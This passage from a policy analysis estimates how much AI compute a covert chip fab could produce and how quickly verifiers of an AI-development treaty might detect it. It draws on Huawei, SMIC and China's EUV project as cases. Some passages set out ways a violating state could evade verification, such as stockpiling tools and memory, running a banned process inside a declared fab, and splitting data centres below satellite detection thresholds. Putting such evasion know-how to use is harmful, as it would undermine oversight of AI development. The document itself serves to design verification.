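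All three figures fall if the state starts with an existing building. It might convert a legal fab that makes older chips and already has a cleanroom, power and a reason to receive deliveries. TSMC is openly doing something similar in Tainan, where it is converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips. Counted from the installation of equipment, without the first row of the table, the totals are a little under two years, just over three years and six and a half years.

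## From wafers to computing power that matters

To date the useful output of a fab, an analyst has to convert its wafers into AI compute. Four numbers are enough for a first estimate:

C = W × N × Y × P

C is the computing power produced each month, in H100e; W is the number of wafers started each month; N is the number of chips that fit on a wafer; Y is the yield; and P is the performance of one chip, in H100e. The usual way to find P is to divide the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI's growth, uses this method in its database *AI Chip Sales*.

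Both cases below assume 5,000 wafers a month, a little less than the first-stage capacity TSMC plans for its second Kumamoto fab. One is a mature 5 nm-class line, and the other is a weak 7 nm line.

| | 5 nm-class line | 7 nm line |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips per wafer | 63 | 80 |
| Yield | 44% | 14% |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 0.3 |
| H100e per wafer | 28 | 3.4 |
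| **H100e per month** | **About 139,000** | **About 17,000** |

Yield and chip performance each account for roughly a threefold difference between the two lines. Either line's output would be noticeable on a world scale. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, the main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.5 million a month. The 5 nm-class line would have added 9% to that monthly total, making more in one month than the 132,000 H100e Huawei shipped in the whole quarter. The 7 nm line would have added about 1%.

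### Checking the inputs

The number of chips per wafer is geometry. For a chip of area A, in square centimetres, on a 30 cm wafer,

N ≈ 707/A − 94/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For an H100 processor, which measures 8.14 cm², the formula gives 63 chips per wafer. Eighty chips per wafer corresponds to a chip area of 6.65 cm², the size of the processor chips in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

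Both yields are illustrative. The 44% assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and the 14% assumes 0.3. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei provides a rough check. By its estimate, if 70% of Huawei's 1.37 cm² phone processors work, only 12% of 8 cm² chips from the same line would. The same defect density would give a yield of about 18% for a chip the size of an Ascend. So 14% is a fair guess for a poorly performing line, though it is well below Huawei's reported yield of nearly 40%.

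The performance figure of 0.3 H100e is also slightly low. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e. About 1.07 million of them are the newer Ascend 950, which has half the performance of an H100. The rest are 910Cs, which must therefore average about 0.8 H100e, or 0.4 for each of their two processor chips.

A better chip design would raise the 7 nm line's output more than correcting either of those numbers would. Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two processor chips of about 4 cm² instead of two of 6.65 cm², probably to improve yield. About 143 of the smaller chips fit on a wafer, 30% of them would work at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, and each working chip contributes about 0.25 H100e. The same 5,000 wafers would produce about 54,000 H100e a month, three times the figure in the table. The 5 nm-class line's output would also rise, to about 227,000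 H100e a month, if its owner sold chips with a few faulty blocks switched off, as Nvidia does, and yield reached 72%.

The 5 nm-class line assumes a state with EUV machines and a working process to copy. For a state without them, 17,000 to 54,000 H100e a month is more realistic.

These figures assume production at full rate. If wafer starts and yield both climb steadily from zero during an 18-month ramp, the fab's total output over those 18 months equals only six months at full rate. The 5 nm-class line would still produce 830,000 H100e in that time, so it might pass an important threshold before anyone would say it was in volume production.

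### How much compute would matter

Several proposed agreements would cap training runs at levels that fairly few chips could reach in a year. An H100 running at 40% of its peak rate, a reasonable assumption for training, performs about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that 40 H100s would reach in a year. The highest cap in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared is 10^27 operations, which would take 40,000 H100s a year. The weak 7 nm line would make chips equivalent to 40,000 H100s in under three months.

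By that standard, almost any working fab would matter. But the draft treaty's limits are cautious because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and a serious AI programme needs compute for more than a single training run. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A covert programme would still need compute for experiments, though it would have no customers to serve.

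Two groups that have thought about covert projects use larger numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team wrote the draft treaty, expects some chips to escape monitoring. In a discussion of the draft, a member of that team guessed the total at between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e. The guess is about how much computing power would go unmonitored, not how much would be dangerous, but it is still a useful comparison. If verifiers already have to accept an unmonitored stock of that size, a covert fab changes their position once it has added a comparable amount.

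*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. One branch includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, in a world with about 200 million at the start of 2029. The project progresses slowly because it has only 0.25% of the world's compute. In the scenario, 500,000 H100e is therefore enough to keep a project going for years, but not enough to win quickly.

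Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A state with 500,000 H100e would have more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and better algorithms to run on it.

The table gives the time each line would need at full rate.

| Threshold | H100e | 5 nm-class line | 7 nm line |
|---|---|---|---|
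| Low end of the MIRI guess | 10,000 | 2 days | 18 days |
| OpenAI at the end of 2023 | 103,000 | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| High end of the MIRI guess, and Plan A's covert project | 500,000 | 3.6 months | 30 months |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1 year | 8½ years |
| 1% of Plan A's world stock | 2 million | 14 months | 10 years |

The choice of threshold makes little difference for a good production line, which reaches every threshold in the table within 14 months. That is short compared with the three to nine years it takes to build the fab. For a weak line, the choice can matter more than the construction time.

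### Why the threshold moves

The figures above use fixed thresholds, but a fab that breaks ground today would not reach volume production for years. By then, the significance of a given amount of compute will have changed, in a way that depends on what the threshold is meant to capture.

Suppose a covert stock matters once it reaches a certain share of the world's compute. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the stock had tripled in a year. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the largest sites came to about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of deployed compute, which implies some 44 million worldwide. This estimate is loose because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. Forecast production gives a similar figure. Epoch AI expects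 Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026. If Nvidia keeps its share of about two-thirds, all suppliers together will add roughly 35 million, bringing the total to about 55 million by the end of the year.

A covert fab with constant output cannot keep up with growth like that. If the fab makes R H100e a year and the world stock starts at S and grows at a continuous rate k, the fab's share after t years at full rate is

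share = R·t / (S·exp(kt))

The share peaks after 1/k years, at R/(e·k·S), where e is about 2.72, and then declines. If the world has 200 million H100e and that stock keeps tripling every year, the 5 nm-class line's share would peak at 0.28% after 11 months, and the 7 nm line's share would never exceed 0.04%. The 5 nm-class line would reach 1% only if world growth slowed to 36% a year or less, and the 7 nm line only if it slowed to below 4%.

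If the threshold is instead the compute needed for a particular dangerous task, it falls as algorithms improve. Suppose a project needs 500,000 H100e when a state breaks ground, and the requirement halves every year. After five years, the middle estimate for building a covert fab, the project needs fewer than 16,000 H100e, which even the weak line would make in a month. If the requirement falls by only 20% a year, the project still needs 164,000 H100e after five years, which would take the weak line ten months.

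Nobody knows which rate would apply under an agreement. The draft treaty would restrict research into better algorithms, which should slow the decline, but a covert project could do its own research, and legal research would still make some progress. Efficiency in running models also matters. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so an average H100e did about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

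In a third situation, an agreement pauses the production of AI chips when the world has 200 million H100e. The weak line would then take ten years to reach 1% of the total, and the better one would take 14 months. If governments also scrapped nine-tenths of the chips, those times would fall to one year for the weak line and about six weeks for the better one. A small covert stock matters more when there is less legal compute, so an agreement with deeper cuts would need more sensitive verification.

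A share of world compute is the right measure for someone worried about the balance of power between states. It is too loose for someone worried that any project might build a dangerous system, because a project doesn't become safer when other people buy more chips. That reader should use an absolute amount of compute and reduce it every year.

### Memory, packaging and electricity

The formula counts only working processor chips, which still need memory and a place to run. Memory is currently the tightest limit in China. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028, when it would reach about a million H100e a year.

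Making HBM in secret would mean hiding another large factory. In the forecast that Epoch AI uses, the memory maker CXMT would start about 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028. Huawei would get about two-thirds of that supply. At those proportions, the weak 7 nm line would need roughly 10,000 memory wafers a month, twice its own capacity.

A state could avoid this by stockpiling HBM in advance. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, shortly before American export controls took effect. The weak line makes enough processors for 28,000 Ascend 910Cs a month, and each 910C takes eight 16 GB stacks, so the stockpile would last almost five years. Reaching 500,000 H100e would use about half of it. The 5 nm-class line would need fewer stacks per unit of compute. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, equivalent to five such stacks, so 500,000 of them would take 2.5 million.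 Monitoring HBM factories would therefore constrain a covert fab only if verifiers could also account for the stacks made before monitoring began.

Using slower memory, as in half of Huawei's 2026 chips, is another way around the shortage. This memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 in the version with HBM. Chips with slower memory can still do arithmetic-heavy work, such as reading a long prompt, but they are worse at generating text. The H100e measure does not capture this difference because it includes only arithmetic.

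Packaging causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes in its estimate of Huawei's stockpile that 80% of packaged chips work. At that rate, the better line would take 4.5 months instead of 3.6 to produce 500,000 H100e, and the weaker line would take 37 months instead of 30. China has long experience in packaging, so this step would probably slow it less than memory would.

The finished chips need a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each including cooling and other overheads. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records has about 700,000 H100e and draws 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts each. A stock of 500,000 H100e would need between 550 and 800 megawatts, and more if the chips came from an older process. Even 550 megawatts is more than 5,000 times what Miller's small centrifuge plant would draw. A state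 could spread the chips over 50 sites of 11 to 16 megawatts each, or mix them into its declared data centres, but splitting them up would make it harder to use them all for one training run.

Software is a less visible limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. A stock of domestically made chips may provide less usable computing power than its H100e total, at least until its owners have spent some years learning to use it.

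All these limits delay meaningful output, so an estimate that leaves them out is more cautious from the verifier's point of view. The exception is a state that has already stockpiled memory and built data centres for legal use. For that state, the fab itself would be the slowest part.

### Hiding chips instead of making them

A state that wants secret compute doesn't need a fab if it can hide chips that already exist. Plan A estimates how much compute China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming China started a year before a deal and both sides were competent. Its 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e in a world of 200 million. The weak line would need one to 14 years to make as much, on top of the years it takes to build the line.

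Smuggling shows that diversion on this scale is possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. About 480,000 H100e arrived in 2025, an average of 40,000 a month, more than twice the output of the weak line.

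That range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much smuggling stays hidden. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e, many of them still only alleged. Epoch AI assumed that such cases reveal between 10% and 80% of the chips diverted, with a central guess of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, was slightly higher.

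Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used trade records to trace 50 diverted shipments, worth only $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

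The 3% that smugglers achieved is more than double the top of Plan A's range, but the two numbers measure different things. The smugglers had at least two years and did not need to keep the trade as a whole secret. American officials and journalists knew about it while it was going on. Plan A's figure covers only what a state could hide in about a year without leaving clear proof. An agreement that tracked every chip from the factory would also close off much of the trade that smugglers exploited. Concentrated ownership would make the chips easier to count, since five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a government hiding chips that its own companies had bought legally would have an easier task than a smuggler, because nothing would have to cross a border.

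For the first several years of an agreement, then, hidden chips are the greater worry. They are available at once, may be better than anything a covert fab could make, and require no new process. But the hidden stock can only shrink as chips fail. AI chips generally last several years, though the exact figure is disputed. Suppose a state hides 500,000 H100e on the day it breaks ground on a covert fab, and 10% of its working chips fail each year. After five years it has about 300,000 H100e left. If the weak 7 nm line then starts producing at full rate, its working chips will provide more computing power than the remaining hidden stock after about 17 months, nearly six and a half years after ground-breaking. The 5 nm-class line would take about two months.

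A covert fab therefore mainly threatens long agreements. A state would gain little by building one if the pause lasted only three or four years. If it lasted ten years or more, a covert fab may be the only way to keep a secret programme supplied, and a state that had already hidden chips could wait for the fab to produce more.

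## What happened when chipmakers kept fabs and processes secret

No agreement limits chip production yet, so nobody has had to find a covert fab. The closest cases come from China, where American export controls have given chipmakers a reason to keep their work secret since 2019. Huawei hid its part in a group of new fabs. SMIC shipped 7 nm chips for a year before outsiders publicly identified them. A state project built an EUV lithography machine in a closed laboratory.

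### Huawei's plants in Shenzhen

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from selling American technology to listed firms without a licence. Tighter rules in 2020 also stopped foreign chipmakers from working for Huawei, so it needed its own fabs. Toolmakers could not legally sell American machines to a fab that Huawei openly owned, but they could still sell many of them to a company that was not on the list.

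Construction of three plants began in 2022 in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters. In August 2023, Bloomberg made public a warning that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, had presented to its members. According to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), the SIA said Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022 with an estimated $30 billion in state funding, had bought at least two existing plants, and was building three others.

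The SIA was probably right that Huawei was building fabs behind other companies' names, since several later investigations reached the same conclusion. The American government already suspected at least one of those companies, PXW, a Shenzhen start-up run by a former Huawei executive, and had put it on the Entity List in December 2022. Press accounts of the SIA's presentation do not specify what kind of chips the new plants would make. The SIA's count of five fabs was either too low or soon out of date, since the alleged network had 11 by July 2026, according to *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026). Huawei denies that the network exists.

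In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) mapped the companies' ownership and matched some of them to buildings in satellite images. They found that Pengjin, a company not on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pengjin could import nearly all the machines that PXW could not. Patel and colleagues inferred that machines or wafers would cross the street. That is a reasonable inference, but the images show only that the two buildings are neighbours.

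The Financial Times published the first detailed account of the Guanlan plants in May 2025. Its reporters talked to people familiar with the project, visited the area around the sites, and obtained satellite images. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* reproduces the story's opening, which describes three factories in "the same distinctive style". The newspaper's sources said Huawei ran one of them and would make 7 nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips there. The toolmaker SiCarrier ran the second, and the memory company SwaySure ran the third.

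The images established when and where the plants were built, but not who controlled them or what was inside. Claims about those two points rely mainly on unnamed sources.

Ownership is still in dispute. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open, one by the end of that year and two in 2026. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), it was uncertain who owned them, and Huawei denied planning any fabs of its own. These cannot all be the Guanlan plants, two of which are for tools and memory. The report and the denial may both be narrowly true, because a company can direct a fab without owning shares in it. An agreement that made owners responsible for declaring their fabs would have the same difficulty telling ownership from control.

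The reports' claims about purpose were better supported. SiCarrier had shown about 30 chipmaking tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, two months before the story. *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (DIGITIMES, July 2026) reported that Huawei and SwaySure had started a project to build a memory fab in Shenzhen, with a target of 140,000 wafers a month. The project would fit SwaySure's supposed role, though the target does not show that the fab will produce that much.

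The accounts of PXW's process conflict. Patel and colleagues describe PXW as a maker of advanced processors, but the Financial Times, as summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), lists it among makers of older ones. Reports also differ on whether the Huawei-run plant was operating. TrendForce reported that it would not be fully operational for at least a year, partly because Huawei planned to rely on untested Chinese machines. heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, citing the same story, describes the plant as already in operation. An analyst who had read only heise's article would conclude that the plant was discovered too late.

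As of December 2026, no public source appears to have confirmed what the Huawei-run plant produces. If the first AI-chip plant in the August 2025 report is the one at Guanlan, it should have started by the end of 2025, three to four years after ground-breaking. That is close to the 42 months to first working wafers in the middle estimate for a covert fab. Even if the plant started on schedule, most of the yield ramp would still be to come.

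The machines may also have held the plant back. China began limited production of its own immersion DUV machines only in mid-2026 (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). These machines print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. In September Huawei was still pushing its suppliers' lithography machines into SMIC's fabs. The flagship machine uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). The best guess is that the Guanlan line is running at low volume or still testing its process, but no outsider can say so with confidence.

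### SMIC's 7 nm chips

In 2017, SMIC publicly announced SN2, the plant where it later developed its 7 nm process, on the same Shanghai campus as an older fab. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* cites a Chinese investment firm that wrote in June 2020 that SMIC planned to process 35,000 7 nm wafers a month there. In December 2020, the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, with rules aimed at chips of 10 nm and below. Foreign governments therefore knew that SMIC was trying to make advanced chips, but they still had to find out whether it had succeeded.

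TechInsights took apart the processor of MinerVa, a computer built to mine Bitcoin, and concluded that SMIC had made it with 7 nm technology. The most advanced SMIC process TechInsights had seen before was 14 nm. According to Stratfor's *China* (2022), Bloomberg reported the finding on 21 July 2022, and SMIC had been making the chip since at least July 2021.

TechInsights judged the process correctly and did not overstate what it could do. Its first images suggested a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*. But a mining chip is easier to make than a phone or AI processor because it contains little of the dense memory they need. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* said only that the technology might lead to a true 7 nm process with dense memory as well as logic. Taking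 one chip apart also could not show how many SMIC could make.

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a more complex 7 nm processor from SMIC. CSIS reports that Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with such chips that year. American leaders seemed surprised. A week after the launch, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said he would not comment until the government knew more about the chip. Yet Chinese industry executives had discussed the coming phone publicly in July. CSIS suggests that this information may not have reached the people in charge, or that intelligence agencies knew more than the government said.

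It took even longer to learn where some of SMIC's equipment came from. In March 2024, more than two and a half years after the first chips shipped, Koc and Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC had used machines from two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research.

TechInsights' discovery came a year after SMIC's first product, so L is minus one year if measured to that product. To have millions of phone chips ready for August 2023, SMIC must have been producing in volume by about that spring, some nine months after the discovery. Measured to that date, L is about plus nine months.

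L would be longer if meaningful output were defined as a stock of AI chips. An industry source told CSIS that in autumn 2023 SMIC was devoting about a third of its 35,000 advanced wafers a month to 7 nm. If SMIC had used all of those roughly 12,000 wafers for AI chips and matched the weak 7 nm line described earlier, at 3.4 H100e per wafer, it would have made about 40,000 H100e a month. Its total would have passed 500,000 in roughly September 2024, giving an L of just over two years. SMIC's yields in 2023 were probably too low for that, which would make the date even later.

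### The EUV machine

On 17 December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen (full story in Daily Sabah, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Former ASML engineers had finished the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by the time of the report.

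The project took precautions like those of a weapons programme. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Some Huawei staff on chip teams slept at work during the week, and those on more sensitive tasks had limited phone access. Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. The project bought parts from old ASML machines, sometimes through intermediary companies that concealed the buyer.

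Even so, the project left traces for years. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML's Chinese employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, moved to a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers in March 2025. An analyst could have learned from these traces that China was working seriously on EUV, but not that a complete machine existed. In April 2025, when the prototype was probably already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, which may still be true of a commercial machine.

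People who knew about the project revealed it, as the US National Academies would have expected with a large workforce, but it took them a long time. Reuters traced the recruitment drive to 2019 and described thousands of engineers across many companies and institutes. Suppose an average of only 1,000 people could have exposed the project, and each had a 0.05% chance of doing so per year, the illustrative figure used earlier. The hazard would be 0.5 a year, and the project would have had a 95% chance of becoming public within six years. It stayed out of the news for about that long, so either the real chance per person was lower or far fewer people knew enough to expose it. The second explanation is likely because the project kept its teams apart.

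The government aimed to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was optics, because the team struggled to match the mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 but did not get to commercial chips until 2019. China should need less time because it has a finished design to copy and veterans who helped build it.

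As of December 2026, there was still no public sign that the prototype had produced working chips. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machines (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). There was no timetable, and Chinese fabs still relied on DUV. The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put at three to five years from mass production. Its output was 15 watts, compared with 250 watts or more for ASML's commercial sources.

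Outside experts are more pessimistic than the project's insiders. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that they doubt China can build a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years earlier, and that he had not yet heard of a fab using it in mass production. His example is a good reason to be cautious about announcements, but it is weaker evidence about the Shenzhen prototype, which nobody announced. The start-up's 15 watts also don't show how powerful the secret machine is.

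### The lead times

Because there is no agreed threshold for AI compute, the table uses volume production as a stand-in for meaningful output. It gives rounded figures in years and uses planned dates for Guanlan and the EUV machine. The first row assumes that the SIA's three plants under construction included those at Guanlan.

| Case | How it came to light | Start to detection | L, to first product | L, to volume production |
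|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanlan plants (2022) | Trade group's warning, August 2023 | 1 | +2¼ | At least +2¾ |
| Guanlan plants (2022) | Images, visits and sources, May 2025 | 3 | +¾ | At least +1 |
| SMIC 7 nm (plant announced 2017) | Chip taken apart, July 2022 | 5 | −1 | +¾ |
| SMIC 7 nm (plant announced 2017) | Huawei phone, August 2023 | 6 | −2 | −¼ |
| EUV machine (about 2019) | Insiders, December 2025 | 6 to 7 | +2 to +5 | Longer |

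For the EUV machine, "first product" means its first working chips. Reuters described the prototype about ten months after it was completed. That was too late to stop China from building one, but early relative to chip production, because a fab would need several reliable machines and then a process to run on them.

SMIC's result is the most reliable of the three because its chips exist and anyone can examine them. The figures for Guanlan and the EUV machine depend on schedules that may slip, and any delay would lengthen L even though nobody had detected anything sooner.

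### How a treaty case would differ

No treaty required China to declare its fabs or allowed inspectors to ask to see them. Satellites could see the Guanlan buildings from 2022, but the public did not learn in any detail who was behind them and what they were for until 2025. Under a treaty that required declarations and allowed inspections, verifiers would only have to recognise an undeclared building as a possible fab and ask to go inside. They could ask during construction, before anyone knew the process or the owner, so detection would probably take less than the three years it took at Guanlan.

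A violator would also hide more than Huawei did. Huawei kept secrets mostly to get around export controls and protect its commercial plans, and it had little reason to disguise the buildings. Some of the companies involved also wanted customers. SiCarrier exhibited its machines at a trade fair, and Huawei put SMIC's processor in a mass-market phone. A state violating a treaty could camouflage the site or put the fab inside an existing factory, and detection would then take longer than it did in Shenzhen.

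The difference is greatest for SMIC. TechInsights could identify its process because SMIC's customer sold the chips in a Bitcoin miner. Without that miner, the public would probably have waited at least another year to learn that SMIC had made 7 nm chips. A state making AI chips for a secret programme would keep them in its own data centres, so no outside laboratory would get one unless somebody smuggled it out. Analysts should therefore not count on laboratory analysis of chips when estimating how soon a covert fab would be found.

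Foreign purchases also made the Chinese network easier to detect. Patel and colleagues estimated that American companies supplied more than half of the equipment Huawei's fabs were buying in 2024, and those sales left invoices, shipping records and people who had installed the machines. A state that stockpiled tools before joining an agreement, or made its own, would leave fewer such records after the agreement began. Detection would again be slower, but Chinese-made tools would also delay output, so L could rise or fall.

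Intelligence services may have known about all three projects before the press did, which would make the true times to detection shorter and L longer. The Entity List shows that American officials suspected PXW eight months before the SIA's warning became public and knew about SMIC's ambitions seven months before its first 7 nm chips, but no comparable evidence is public for the EUV prototype. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and high-tech workers, but this does not show that the Dutch knew about the prototype. Sullivan's reaction to the phone is also a reason not to assume that intelligence services were always far ahead of the press.

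The three cases are also less independent than they look, because Huawei had a part in each and the United States was watching China's chip industry more closely than any other. A smaller state might attract less attention, but it would find it much harder to build an advanced fab. The cases include only projects that came to light, which makes detection look faster than it is, as in the enrichment record.

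SMIC developed a forbidden process inside a known fab, which is a harder problem than an undeclared building. Industry sources told CSIS that more than 90% of the equipment for one generation of chips can sometimes be reused for the next. Partly for that reason, the American government approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, in the months around its addition to the Entity List. The machines were legal for making older chips but could also make newer ones. Two of SMIC's fabs, only one of which is on the Entity List, are joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them, according to Patel and colleagues.

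Under a treaty that allowed 28 nm chips and banned 7 nm ones, a state could declare a 28 nm fab and secretly run a 7 nm line inside it. Satellite images would show a legal building receiving legal machines. The state would also save the 20 months that the middle estimate allows for building a shell and cleanroom. Unless inspectors could examine the wafers, detection would take longer than at Guanlan and output would come sooner, both of which would reduce L.

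## Estimating the warning time for a covert fab

The warning time for a covert fab depends on which kind of evidence reaches the verifiers, and how early. Satellites can photograph the building site years before any chipmaking machine arrives, but a laboratory can take apart a chip only after the fab has made it.

### When the evidence would appear

The table uses the middle schedule for a covert fab. Machines start to arrive in month 20, the first working wafers come out in month 42, and volume production begins in month 60. These dates are judgements, and they assume that the state has no machines in storage and that a new one takes at least a year to build and deliver.

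| Evidence | First appears (month) | Months before volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Excavation and construction | 0 | 60 |
| Orders for machines | 0 to 8 | 52 to 60 |
| Hiring and transfer of engineers | 8 to 20 | 40 to 52 |
| New power lines and substations | 10 to 20 | 40 to 50 |
| Regular supplies of gases, chemicals and blank wafers | 30 to 34 | 26 to 30 |
| Construction of data centres for the chips | 30 to 42 | 18 to 30 |
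| Finished chips | 42 or later | 18 or fewer |

All the evidence except the finished chips appears before the fab has made anything useful, but the earliest evidence is the vaguest. A large excavation could become almost any kind of factory, and the public took about three years to learn in any detail what the buildings at Guanlan were for. Orders for machines are much more specific. Few firms sell advanced lithography machines, and a buyer who orders several along with matching etching and deposition equipment is almost certainly equipping a fab.

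Hiring is a useful sign of a covert fab because the skills are rare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggests that verifiers track them. A fab that needed several hundred such people would leave noticeable gaps elsewhere. Tracking supplies is less promising. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking, and a state with legal fabs already buys the same gases and chemicals in bulk.

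Satellites may find the data centres more easily than the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less useful for identifying a fab because many other factories also need a lot of cooling. If a state spread 500,000 H100e over the 50 sites suggested earlier, each site would be just above the 10-megawatt threshold. The state would have to hide those sites as well as the fab, and start building many of them before the fab reached volume production.

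Two kinds of preparation would make the most useful rows of the table irrelevant. A state could buy its machines before an agreement begins, so that the orders are old and were legal at the time, or it could use an existing building, so that there is no construction to see.

### A staged estimate

Since the evidence changes as the project advances, the hazard rate should change too. With hazards h and durations T for three stages, the earlier formula gives the chance of discovery before volume production as

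P = 1 − exp(−(h₁T₁ + h₂T₂ + h₃T₃))

The example below allows two years for construction, one year for installing machines, and a year and a half for the yield ramp. The total is 54 months, slightly less than the middle schedule, because the example has no separate stage for qualifying the process. The hazards are illustrative. Construction has the lowest because the evidence is vague, and installation has the highest because suppliers, shippers and technicians all become involved in a short time. The ramp falls between them because it involves fewer new outsiders but more staff.

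| Stage | Years | Hazard per year | Hazard × years | Share of fabs found | Warning before volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | 2½ to 4½ years |
| Installation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26% | 1½ to 2½ years |
| Yield ramp | 1½ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 18% | Up to 1½ years |
| Still hidden at volume production | | | | 22% | None |

The products add up to 1.5, so the chance of discovery in time is 1 − exp(−1.5), or about 78%. The median discovery comes 2.6 years after ground-breaking, which leaves 23 months of warning.

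In these figures, a fab is discovered when an intelligence service becomes confident that it exists. If public confirmation takes another year, only 67% of fabs are confirmed before volume production, because the service would have to be confident no later than six months into the third stage.

The enrichment record suggests lower hazards than these. Corrected for plants that intelligence services missed, it gives a hazard of about 0.13 a year, or a 44% chance of discovery over four and a half years. The uncorrected hazard of 0.23 gives 64%, and the 95% confidence interval for the median detection time corresponds to chances from 18% to 71%. The 78% figure therefore assumes that fabs are easier to find than centrifuge plants, with an average hazard about 1.4 to 2.6 times as high.

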